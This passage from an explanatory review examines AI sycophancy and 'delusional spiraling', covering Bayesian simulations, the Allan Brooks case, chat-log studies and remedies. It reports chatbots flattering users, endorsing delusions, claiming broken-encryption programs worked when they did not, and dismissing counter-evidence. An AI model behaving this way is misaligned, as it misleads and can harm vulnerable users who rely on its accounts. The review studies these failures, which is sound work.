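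Cheng and colleagues write that sycophantic AI distorts people's judgment, and Anat Perry's *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, agrees. Calling a judgment distorted requires some idea of the correct one. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict can serve as a stand-in. By that standard, affirmation made people less accurate. The criticised groups rated the behaviour below the midpoint of 4, on the "wrong" side, and the affirmed groups rated it above the midpoint.

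But the forum's verdict is only one community's opinion, taken from its top comment. The researchers also picked conflicts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, which may be less clear-cut than most. In the story about the aunt, the girl's father and aunt both told her she had done nothing wrong. People who share their view would say the affirming reply made participants more accurate.

Participants rated how right the behaviour was, not how confident they were in that judgment. A move from 4 to 5 could reflect a change in the judgment or in their confidence in it, so these ratings can't show whether anyone became overconfident.

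The real conflicts had no outside verdict, and the researchers had chosen situations in which reasonable people could support either side. But participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the two groups should have behaved about equally well on average, and accurate ratings would have had about the same average in both. The actual averages were 1.04 points apart, so at least one group's average rating must have been wrong by about half a point or more.

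The experiment can't show whether the affirmed group was too easy on itself or the criticised group was too hard on itself. The instructions fixed each chatbot's verdict before the participant typed anything, so the verdict was not evidence about the conflict. Some affirmed participants may have missed a reason to apologise, or some criticised participants may have felt they should apologise for things that were not their fault.

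## A simulated rational user who is led astray

In the experiments on personal conflicts, nobody could say for certain who was right or see how the participants reasoned. In a simulation, the designers choose the right answer and decide how the user reasons. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explain "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot. The simulated user applies Bayes' rule without error, so careless thinking can't explain any false beliefs it comes to hold.

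### One round of conversation

The user wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out 50% confident in each statement. Every round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random from her own belief. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
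2. The chatbot looks up two facts, which the user can't see. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

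The *sycophancy rate* is the chance that the chatbot selects its reply to please the user in a given round instead of replying impartially. A *catastrophic spiral* is a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1.

A true fact can support a false claim, as when a genuine report of a severe reaction supports the claim that vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation, such a fact has a 3/5 chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so it raises the user's confidence in the false claim from 50% to 60%. A fact that supports the truth lowers her confidence from 50% to 40%.

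Suppose she has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, so her confidence in the falsehood falls to 48% on average. Now suppose the chatbot can report only true facts but always picks whichever of two facts better supports her view. It reports a misleading fact unless both point to the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears a misleading fact 64% of the time, and her confidence in the falsehood rises to 52.8% on average, although everything she hears is true.

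If she had said that vaccines are safe, the same chatbot would have reported a supporting fact 84% of the time and a misleading one 16% of the time. At 50% confidence she is equally likely to voice either opinion, so she hears a misleading fact 40% of the time overall, the same rate as with the impartial chatbot. The factual sycophant therefore does no harm on average in the first round, but it does in later rounds, because what she has heard affects what she says next.

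### From one round to a hundred

The user is 60% confident in the falsehood after one misleading fact, 69% after two and 77% after three. As her confidence grows, she voices the falsehood more often, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it. With a factual sycophant that tries to please her in every round, most of the facts she hears point to the truth until her confidence in the falsehood passes about 71%, after which most are misleading.

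She reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than truthful ones. The table shows how often that happens with four chatbots when each follows its strategy in every round.

| Chatbot | Misleading reply after she voices the falsehood | Misleading reply after she voices the truth | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | under 1% |
| Factual sycophant | 64% | 16% | about 15% |
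| Random inventor | 50% | 50% | about 23% |
| Inventing sycophant | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last rate comes from the simulation, and the other three follow from the reply percentages. The 15% is for a conversation of unlimited length and would be slightly lower over 100 rounds. The random inventor makes up facts regardless of the user's opinion, and its rate is based on the assumption that these facts support each side equally often.

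The inventing sycophant misleads half its users because its replies contain no information about vaccines. Users who happen to lean towards the truth early on end up sure of it, and the rest end up sure of the falsehood. In Batista and Griffiths' number-puzzle model, which they tested on people, users similarly end up sure of different things.

Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with one that invents facts at random separates the effect of sycophancy from that of ordinary unreliability. Both chatbots made things up at the same rate, but the sycophantic one caused significantly more spirals at every rate above zero. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic only 10% of the time caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one, whether or not the chatbot could invent facts. When a sycophantic chatbot reports only true facts and is sycophantic less than about 42% of the time, most of the facts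 the user hears point to the truth, even if she always voices the falsehood. The extra spirals therefore can't come from evidence that favors the falsehood overall. The chatbot only makes a run of misleading facts more likely and recovery from it slower.

Restricting a chatbot to true statements helps a lot in this simulation, but it helps less when the chatbot has more facts to choose from. With two facts, it can find a misleading one 64% of the time. With five, the figure would be 92%, and with ten, over 99%, which is almost as bad as inventing facts. A real chatbot that searches the web sees far more than two facts, so the simulation may make truthfulness look more protective than it is.

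### A user who knows about the flattery

The user so far reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. She never questions her only source, even after dozens of replies that agree with her, so "ideal Bayesian" is a generous description. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot chooses its sycophantic replies but not how often it gives them. This user starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and updates her beliefs about the rate and about vaccines together.

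If the user knew that a sycophantic chatbot made things up to please her half the time, she could correct for it. After she voiced the falsehood, the chatbot's agreement would raise her confidence in it from 50% to only 53%, instead of 60%. She would still give an objection full weight, because the chatbot objects only when it is being impartial.

But she has to infer the sycophancy rate from the same replies she uses to learn about vaccines. Suppose she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees 70% of the time. She would see the same level of agreement if vaccines were dangerous and the rate were 25%, or if vaccines were safe and the rate were 50%. She could tell these cases apart by voicing the opposite opinion, because the chatbot would agree with that 55% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. But she voices the opposite opinion less often as she becomes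 surer of the falsehood.

Awareness of the sycophancy still made a large difference. The vertical axis of the chart for informed users runs only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. With a sycophantic chatbot that invented information, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. At rates of 60% and above, they became rarer again because the simulated user noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies. She avoided delusion, but her confidence stayed near 50% and she didn't learn the truth.

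These results are less alarming than they sound. The informed user's assumptions about how the chatbot works are correct, so she is calibrated on average across the sycophancy rates she considers possible. By Bayes' rule, on that same average, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. If she is overconfident with some chatbots, she must be underconfident with others. With 10,000 conversations at each rate, even a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant.

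Surprisingly, the factual sycophant misled informed users more often than the inventing one did. Spirals were significantly more common with it than with an impartial chatbot at every sycophancy rate from 20% upwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention. A simpler reason may be that the factual sycophant's replies remain useful evidence. Even if it always tried to please the user, it would agree with the falsehood 84% of the time if it were true and 64% if it were not. An informed user is therefore right to keep listening, and will reach 99% confidence more often, usually in the truth but occasionally in the falsehood.

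### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to a well-known result in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with an example in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose any investigation, but he must report its result honestly, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

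With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. In 100 cases:

- All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
- So do 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
- The other 40 innocent defendants are cleared.

An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows only 30 are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) explains that the theory is about decision-makers who understand how the information is generated.

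The judge is perfectly calibrated. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and sure of innocence in the other 40, so her average belief in guilt is still the 30% she started with. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has kept her from getting all 100 right, as she would have with a fully revealing investigation.

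The comparison helps to explain why awareness isn't enough, but the two situations differ. The prosecutor always wants the same verdict, whereas the chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. The judge also knows exactly how the evidence was produced, while the informed user has to guess. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a closer case, in which the persuader can privately run more experiments and reveal only the results that suit him. It finds that he can't do as well as an openly committed persuader if he would be tempted to disclose selectively and the other side is sufficiently uncertain how many experiments he can run. Suspicion can therefore limit what a persuader gains, but this doesn't necessarily benefit the listener.

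### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated user learns only from the chatbot, but she could also be given independent facts from elsewhere, each as informative as the ones the chatbot looks up. Once she was nearly certain of the falsehood, two outside facts per round would be enough to move her back towards the truth if the chatbot were a factual sycophant that always tried to please her. She would need six if it were an inventing sycophant. People who talk to friends or read a newspaper should therefore be safer than she is, unless they dismiss what they learn there or ask the chatbot to explain it away.

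The results also depend on how the simulated user chooses which opinion to voice. She sometimes voices the view she thinks less likely, which can lead the chatbot to support the truth. If she always voiced the likelier view, the rate of spirals with the factual sycophant would rise from about 15% to about 27%. If she only asked neutral questions, the chatbot would have no opinion to support, and the rate would fall to that of the impartial chatbot. Open questions had a similar effect in the pilot sessions of the debugging experiment.

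The simulation allows only two possible answers, so the simulated user cannot conclude that a vaccine is safe for most people but risky for a few, or arrive at a belief they had never considered. It also treats every reply as an independent fact, whereas a real chatbot may repeat one point in several ways.

The assumption that the informed user discounts flattery once she detects it is less well supported. According to PPC Land, research cited by Chandra and colleagues found that some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but kept believing them.

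Chandra and colleagues chose their settings to be plausible but did not estimate them from real conversations. They report that a stricter threshold or more initial confidence in the truth reduces the number of spirals without changing which chatbots are worse. The simulation proves that correct reasoning doesn't always prevent people from being misled, since one counterexample is enough to prove this. It doesn't show how often people are misled. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also describes that question as open.

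To show that small risks matter, Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That reasoning applies to measured risks, but the rates in this paper come from a simulation. Even the simulated impartial chatbot misleads somewhat less than 1% of its users, which would be several million people out of a billion. Neither that rate nor the rates for sycophantic chatbots are estimates of how many people real chatbots would mislead.

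### Extensions of the model

Later models keep the feedback loop and change what surrounds it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replace the separate rounds with a continuous equation. They measure belief by its log-odds *H*, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false view, so *H* is zero at 50%. For a user with no prior leaning to either side, and without outside evidence, it changes at the rate

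d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

The first term pushes the belief further in the direction it already leans. Its strength *a* is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The second term pulls the belief back towards 50%, with a strength set by *r*. Any leaning fades if *a* is less than 2*r*, but if *a* is greater, even a slight leaning grows until the two terms balance. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, for example, the user settles at about 90% confidence in whichever side she first leaned towards.

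Strong enough outside evidence can correct the user's false belief. But if the chatbot selects evidence to fit what she already thinks, as the factual sycophant does, that evidence adds to *a* instead of opposing it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for this by starting several conversations in which the user is uncertain but leans slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence. The sharp threshold follows from the equation they chose, which they did not fit to data from real users.

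*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds other people to the simulation. Each user also moves towards the views of her contacts, and a few well-connected "teachers" learn the truth and ignore social pressure. The simulated network eventually abandons the false belief if it has teachers, but otherwise keeps it. This result is unsurprising, because the teachers' confidence in the truth grows without limit. The paper also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when sycophancy satisfies the user, which speeds up the spiral.

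*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on real conversations. The researchers analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then tested whether earlier messages helped to predict later ones. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the person.

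The person's delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the person was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves this out, because its sycophantic chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced. If the user wavers, the simulated chatbot immediately supports her doubts, whereas a real one may continue with its earlier story.

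Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern in time doesn't prove causation, since something outside the conversation could have influenced both sides of it. The labels are also imperfect. When the language model labelled a user's message as delusional, most human raters agreed in 67% of cases. And many of the 19 people came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, so we can't tell from the logs how common such conversations are among chatbot users in general.

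## Long conversations that ended in false certainty

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that together they had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. He later gave the whole conversation to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times. Their article, which DT Next ran in full as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, describes the kind of spiral that the simulation is meant to explain.

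### How the belief grew

At first ChatGPT's answers were straightforward. Then the conversation turned to physics, and Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point when the replies started to become flattering.

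Soon ChatGPT was calling Brooks's vague idea about numbers and time "revolutionary". Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical. Around midnight, eight hours after his question about pi, he asked for an honest opinion. According to Futurism, he also asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," ChatGPT replied, and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real.

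Brooks also wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to break encryption. When they made little headway, it claimed success anyway. Unlike the students in the debugging experiment, who could see their model's score, Brooks could not check the programs himself, so his only measure of success came from the chatbot that was praising him. The reporters consulted the mathematician Terence Tao, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs. He said they mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

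Brooks now believed that the world's cybersecurity was in danger. He tried to warn security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, with messages that ChatGPT drafted. Meanwhile his work suffered, and he skipped meals and stayed up late. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US agency who asked for proof. Experts are more likely to ignore a worthless discovery than a real one, so the lack of replies should have made Brooks less confident. But ChatGPT told him that people weren't replying because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

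Brooks's friends did not correct him either, and some got caught up in the story. They had heard about the mathematics from him, so they could not give him the independent facts that help the simulated user.

### What ended it

The 50 reassurances were very weak evidence, because ChatGPT would probably have said the same whether or not the discovery was real. Even if their errors were slightly independent, with a correlation of 0.9, all 50 together would be as informative as 1.1 independent opinions. Each answer also continued a conversation that already treated the discovery as real. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene.

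The experts' silence kept bothering Brooks, and he asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing could be a hallucination. "The work is sound," it replied. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that the discovery was not real.

Gemini may not have been more reliable than ChatGPT. When the reporters gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked for the next reply, both confirmed the supposed breakthrough much as ChatGPT had. The reporters concluded that Gemini had recognised the delusion because Brooks presented the whole story in his first message. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that the answer depended more on the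 preceding conversation than on which chatbot he asked. Starting a new chat with ChatGPT might not have worked as well, because a memory feature introduced that February let it draw on earlier chats.

Brooks had no history of mental illness, but Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks replied that he had used cannabis for decades without psychological problems. He may still have had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed, and weeks of stress and poor sleep may also have affected his judgment.

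Eugene Torres, whose story Hill told in June 2025, also had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. In an extract published by Longreads (2025), ChatGPT tells him that the world was "built to contain you" and that he is waking up. Other people could check Brooks's belief because it was about mathematics. The idea that the world is a deception is much harder to refute, because someone who believes it can treat any evidence against it as part of the deception.

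### The chat logs of 19 people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across such cases in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. These appear to be the same logs that Mehta and colleagues modelled. Some participants answered a survey that the researchers advertised publicly, on a private social media site and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions.

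The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked which of 28 behaviours each message showed. The researchers then checked 20 messages for each behaviour, with three people rating each message. The table shows how often chatbots displayed six of the behaviours, averaged across participants. It also shows how many of the model's marks most raters agreed with in the check.

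| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Marks that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed that others admired the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Dismissed counter-evidence | 2.7% | none in the check |

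The figures for praise and for endorsing delusions are fairly reliable. The 37.5% for grand significance is much less certain. A chatbot telling a user that they had "birthed the age of conscious emergence" is a clear example of grand significance, but human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 marked messages they checked and often disagreed with each other. If that rate applied to all the marked messages, the true share would be about 12%, though 13 messages are too few for a reliable estimate.

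Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their own messages, about half the chatbots' rate. This difference doesn't show that the chatbots led users into delusions, because longer messages have more room for delusional claims. ChatGPT, for example, wrote about 11 words for every word Brooks wrote.

The 2.7% for dismissing counter-evidence is a share of all chatbot messages, including those where there was no counter-evidence to discuss, so it doesn't show how often chatbots dismissed such evidence when it came up. The check also contained no confirmed example. But the researchers do describe the behaviour in individual logs. One user, who believed that AI was sentient, showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress.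 In another example, the chatbot explained a failed test as merely the first phase of verification. As ChatGPT had done when the experts were silent, these replies gave the user a reason to keep the belief despite evidence against it.

One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The logs aren't enough to determine how much the conversations contributed to this death or to the harm others reported. Some participants had earlier mental health diagnoses, and the researchers had no medical records.

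The researchers also chose only logs from people who had reported harm, so they had no comparison group. To find out which chatbot behaviours contribute to delusions, they would need logs of equally long conversations from people who stayed well. If chatbots ascribed grand significance just as often in those logs, this behaviour alone could not explain what happened to the 19 people in the study.

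Experiments have comparison groups, but they are short. The number puzzle took a typical participant about five minutes, while Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks. Researchers could not ethically assign anyone to a conversation like his. In experiments, the chatbot usually supports or challenges a guess, opinion or conflict that the participant brings, but Brooks brought only a question about pi. His case shows what an experiment of a few minutes could not: how a person and a chatbot can build a belief together over many days, and how the person can then act on it in ways that affect their work and family.

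### How often chatbots validate doubtful beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how common the problem is in ordinary use. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", meaning the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. The frequencies in the table come from a summary by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

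| Rating | What Claude did | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Was sycophantic or left a minor factual error uncorrected | about 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validated a questionable belief, left a misperception unchallenged or gave biased information | about 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirmed a delusional belief or gave fabricated information | about 1 in 1,300 |

Among the moderate and severe cases, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated as users asked for validation and built on what they received. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate found for Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

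The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

These figures are rough. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a rating that is one level off can still confuse "moderate" with "severe". Errors also matter more when the problem is rare. The severe rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the procedure wrongly rated just 1 in 2,500 ordinary conversations as severe, about 600 of those would be false alarms. On the other hand, the first filter discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that had moderate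 or severe problems of any kind the study covered.

The model also had to judge users' beliefs from the conversation alone. Possible distortions most often concerned what another person thought or felt, as when Claude agreed that someone's partner was a narcissist. Claude had too little information to confirm this, but it may have been true. The study therefore measures how often Claude validated beliefs without good grounds, which is not quite the same as how often it validated false ones.

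A rate per conversation also can't be converted into a share of users, because one person who keeps returning to the same delusion may account for many of the severe cases. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a belief like Brooks's across several chats.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies can also miss these problems when they test their models. OpenAI released its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Four days later, the company announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had removed the update and returned users to an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". A passage quoted by Willison (2025) says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

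In its longer explanation a few days later, OpenAI wrote that its tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add one that did.

Sycophantic replies continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, a week after OpenAI announced the return to the earlier version, so the withdrawn update can't have caused the replies that misled him. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

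User ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. In the Claude study, conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it gave lower ratings, because they knew something had gone wrong. Brooks complained to OpenAI only after Gemini told him his discovery was almost certainly false.

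## Attempts to bring confidence back in line

Allan Brooks stopped believing in his false discovery only after he happened to describe it to a second chatbot. Researchers have tested deliberate remedies, such as practice with a cautious AI, feedback on an AI's mistakes, and instructions that make a chatbot less agreeable. They differ in whether they lower confidence in everything or mainly in false beliefs.

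### Practice with a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn better calibration by watching an AI that is less confident than its accuracy would justify. The participants were 300 novices who looked at images of white blood cells and said how likely each one was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They went through three phases:

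1. They judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each.
2. They judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, instead of the right answer.
3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no answers. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments. Another group saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

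An AI that is right 94% of the time should report near certainty about most cells. But the novices were right only about 70% of the time, so they would be badly overconfident if they were equally certain. The cautious display showed them confidence levels closer to what their own skill justified.

| Display during practice | Accuracy, first phase | Change by third phase | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
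| Cautious probabilities | 70.3% | +3.8 points | 0.063 → 0.041 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 69.2% | +3.0 points | 0.062, no clear change |
| Category only | 67.3% | +2.6 points | 0.067, no clear change |

Calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often they came true, fell by about a third in the cautious group and hardly changed in the others. The researchers also fitted a curve relating stated probabilities to outcomes. Its average slope implies that when people in the cautious group were 90% sure, they were right about 65% of the time before practice and 77% afterwards, so their overconfidence fell by about half.

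Practice with the cautious AI did not clearly teach people which cells deserved more confidence. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, and the cautious group's probabilities did not reliably improve more than the others' at separating blasts from other cells. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers mathematically removed each participant's overall overconfidence or underconfidence and found that the judgments had become only slightly more informative, by about the same amount in every group. People seem to have mostly copied the AI's general level of caution.

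This remedy therefore depends on who is practising, since people who were underconfident to begin with might become worse calibrated if they copied the same display. The researchers tested people in one session on one task, so the benefit may not last or carry over to other judgments. They also cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which people's confidence moved towards the average confidence of an AI they worked with, and most became worse calibrated. An assistant that always sounds sure could plausibly have that effect, although nobody in the cell experiment received affirmation.

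### Lowering all confidence or only some of it

An example shows why it matters which judgments people become less confident in. Someone again makes 100 judgments, gets 60 right and is 80% confident in each. Acting on a wrong judgment again costs 100 and checking one costs 25, so checking is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 75%.

A general remedy lowers confidence in every judgment to 60%. A selective remedy leaves the person 90% confident in 50 judgments, 45 of which are right, and 30% confident in the other 50, 15 of which are right.

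| | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 20 points | 0.28 | 4,000 |
| General remedy | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 2,500 |
| Selective remedy | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 1,750 |

Both remedies leave the person perfectly calibrated. But the general remedy makes all their judgments look equally doubtful, so they have to check everything, while the selective remedy lets them check only the doubtful half. If each question had only two possible answers, they could also switch their answers to the 50 doubtful questions and get 80 right instead of 60, without checking any.

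The general remedy is still useful, since it saves 1,500 here. Judging by the reported figures in the cell experiment, the cautious group's Brier score improved from about 0.255 to 0.223. The starting score was slightly worse than always answering "50%". About two-thirds of the gain came from better calibration and the rest from better separation of blasts from other cells, though this separation did not clearly improve more than it did in the other groups.

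### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

People might also learn from experience when to believe an AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then told them which colour an AI had judged most common and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. The AI was right half the time. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

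The AI's confidence score meant something different in each of four groups. The standard AI was probably right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. The reversed AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
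|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, and they were not rejecting more right answers than before. The reversed AI was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who used it did not reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

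These results are encouraging for AI systems that overstate their confidence consistently. But the confidence scores were informative enough for an ideal observer to be right 97% of the time. A chatbot that praises good and bad ideas equally gives users no such information, so they can only learn to ignore its praise. The participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which few chatbot users do.

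### An adviser who keeps being wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have no answer key. In their first two experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even if that answer was false.

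For each student, the chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. It supported the student's answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it always opposed the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Students learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how many students adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

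| Chatbot's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Four wrong answers in a row from the chatbot reduced its influence only when the students received feedback. Even then, most students followed the chatbot, although it had been wrong every time.

A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and some of them got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and feedback, 67% abandoned their correct answer if the chatbot had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

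Feedback on earlier questions did not keep people's confidence in line with their accuracy either. In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers treated 0% confidence as a guess between two options. By that measure, students' average estimate of their chance of being right rose from about 60% to 88%, and the gap between that estimate and their accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to about 41. The chatbot was right about half the time on these questions, so students could have become more accurate only by telling its good arguments from its bad ones.

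The students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one, by 4.0 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, yet followed it just as readily. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might not be correct and told them to think critically. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't make people cautious enough.

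The final question tested whether people would follow a chatbot that disagreed with them. A chatbot that affirms users doesn't need to change their minds, so they may be even less likely to examine what it says. Across the experiments, flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an unreliable adviser may keep its influence partly by being pleasant.

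### Noticing the flattery

Users might also protect themselves by recognising flattery and discounting it. In a 2024 experiment by Carro, people trusted a visibly sycophantic model less. But flattery is not always visible, and only seven of the 24 students in the debugging experiment described a difference related to it.

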